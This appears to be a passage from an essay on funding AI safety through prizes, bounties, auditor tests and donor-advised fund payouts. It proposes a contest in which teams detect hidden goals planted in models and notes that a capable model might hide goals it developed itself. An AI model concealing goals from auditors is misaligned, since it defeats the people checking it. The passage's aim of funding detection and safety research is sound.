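The Alignment Research Center, which ran the first of these, offered up to $50,000 for a proposal but paid no more than $20,000 for any one. Its judges looked for a training method that would work even in cases they invented to make it fail. The prize quickly brought in many partial ideas, but judging them took a lot of expert work because the judges had to understand each proposal, as they would for a grant.

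The Inverse Scaling Prize had a more measurable target, since anyone can test models of different sizes. Google researchers later tried the 11 winning tasks on a larger model. On six of them, performance had fallen as models grew but rose again at the largest size. The prize paid for real observations, but many were less useful as warnings about future models than they first appeared.

The four programs together paid out about $634,000, or 0.04% of one year's philanthropic spending on the field. They show how hard it is to define a result worth paying for, but they give little idea of what a $10 million prize would attract.

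### Can a donor write the right target?

A prize's target has to be something nobody can achieve without making AI safer. A prize for making models obey instructions might pay for a better commercial product. If the prize were for an "aligned" model, the judges would have to decide what counts as aligned, which researchers disagree about.

Donors could spend more on bounties for breaking safety methods, provided that winners report the problem privately first. Bounties suit this work because a person who gets past a safeguard can show exactly how, and one example is enough to prove that the safeguard is imperfect. It is harder to pay for proof that a model is safe, because a list of failed attacks can't establish that. Developers would still have to fix the problems that winners found.

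A donor could also offer a prize for methods that detect planted flaws. One team would give hidden goals to some of 20 models, and competing teams would try to identify which ones. If each model had a 50% chance of having a hidden goal, random guessing would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. However, a planted goal might be much easier to find than one that a more capable model developed by itself and had reason to hide. Organizers could use several planting methods, keep some of them secret until the end, and hold back half the prize unless the winning method also worked on a later generation of models.

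The same test could support the audit commitment. Donors would pay only auditors who had found most of the planted flaws, and would repeat the test every year with new flaws. This would still take expert judgment, but experts would mostly design a few tests instead of reviewing hundreds of applicants. If five experts costing $400,000 each spent a year designing a $100 million program, their time would add 2% to its cost.

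Prize targets are clearest for secure software. In 2025 the US military's research agency paid $4 million to the winner of its AI Cyber Challenge, whose system found and repaired flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used programs. For theory, a retrospective prize may work better, with judges paying for ideas that have proved useful after several years. Such a prize would do little for a researcher who needs a salary now, unless an investor paid that salary in return for part of the prize.

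### Money waiting in donor-advised funds

If donors have neither advisers nor any of these methods, much of their money will probably stay in donor-advised funds (DAFs). US DAFs held more than $326 billion in fiscal year 2024. They pay out an average of 20–25% a year, but that figure includes some transfers between DAFs, and more than a third of accounts make no grants in a given year.

If Anthropic's staff put $60 billion into DAFs and paid out 20% of the balance each year, they would give away about $40 billion in five years, ignoring investment growth. If a third of the money never moved and the rest paid out at 30% a year, the first year's total would still be $12 billion, but the five-year total would fall to $33 billion. This second case is pessimistic because many accounts that make no grants one year will make some later.

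It can make sense for donors to wait before giving. A donor who has just become rich may know little about the field, and a year of reading could prevent a $10 million mistake. In the meantime, the donor's investments may grow, researchers may learn which methods work, and new organizations may be able to use money that nobody can use well today.

Whether to wait a year depends on three numbers: the investment return *r*, the chance *h* that the money will come too late to matter, and the ratio *g* of what a dollar can achieve next year to what it can achieve now. Waiting is better if

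(1 + *r*) × (1 − *h*) × *g* > 1.

With a 7% return and a 10% chance of being too late, a dollar needs to achieve at least 4% more next year than this year for waiting to be worthwhile. If the chance of being too late is 25%, it needs to achieve 25% more. A donor who expects much more money from other donors might think *g* is below 1, which makes waiting look even worse.

Donors also affect *g*, because if everyone waits for better organizations to appear, nobody pays for the training, first hires and trial projects that would create them. An unsure donor could give enough now to build capacity and keep the rest for later, preferably after selling the AI shares in the account. Writing down a deadline for giving the rest would help.

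Some of the waiting money could fund prizes and purchase commitments. A donor can only recommend grants from a DAF, so a promise to pay from one isn't fully reliable. The donor could first move the money to the charity running the prize, and the charity would hold it in safe investments until someone won. If nobody had won after three years, the money could go to research groups named in advance in the prize rules.
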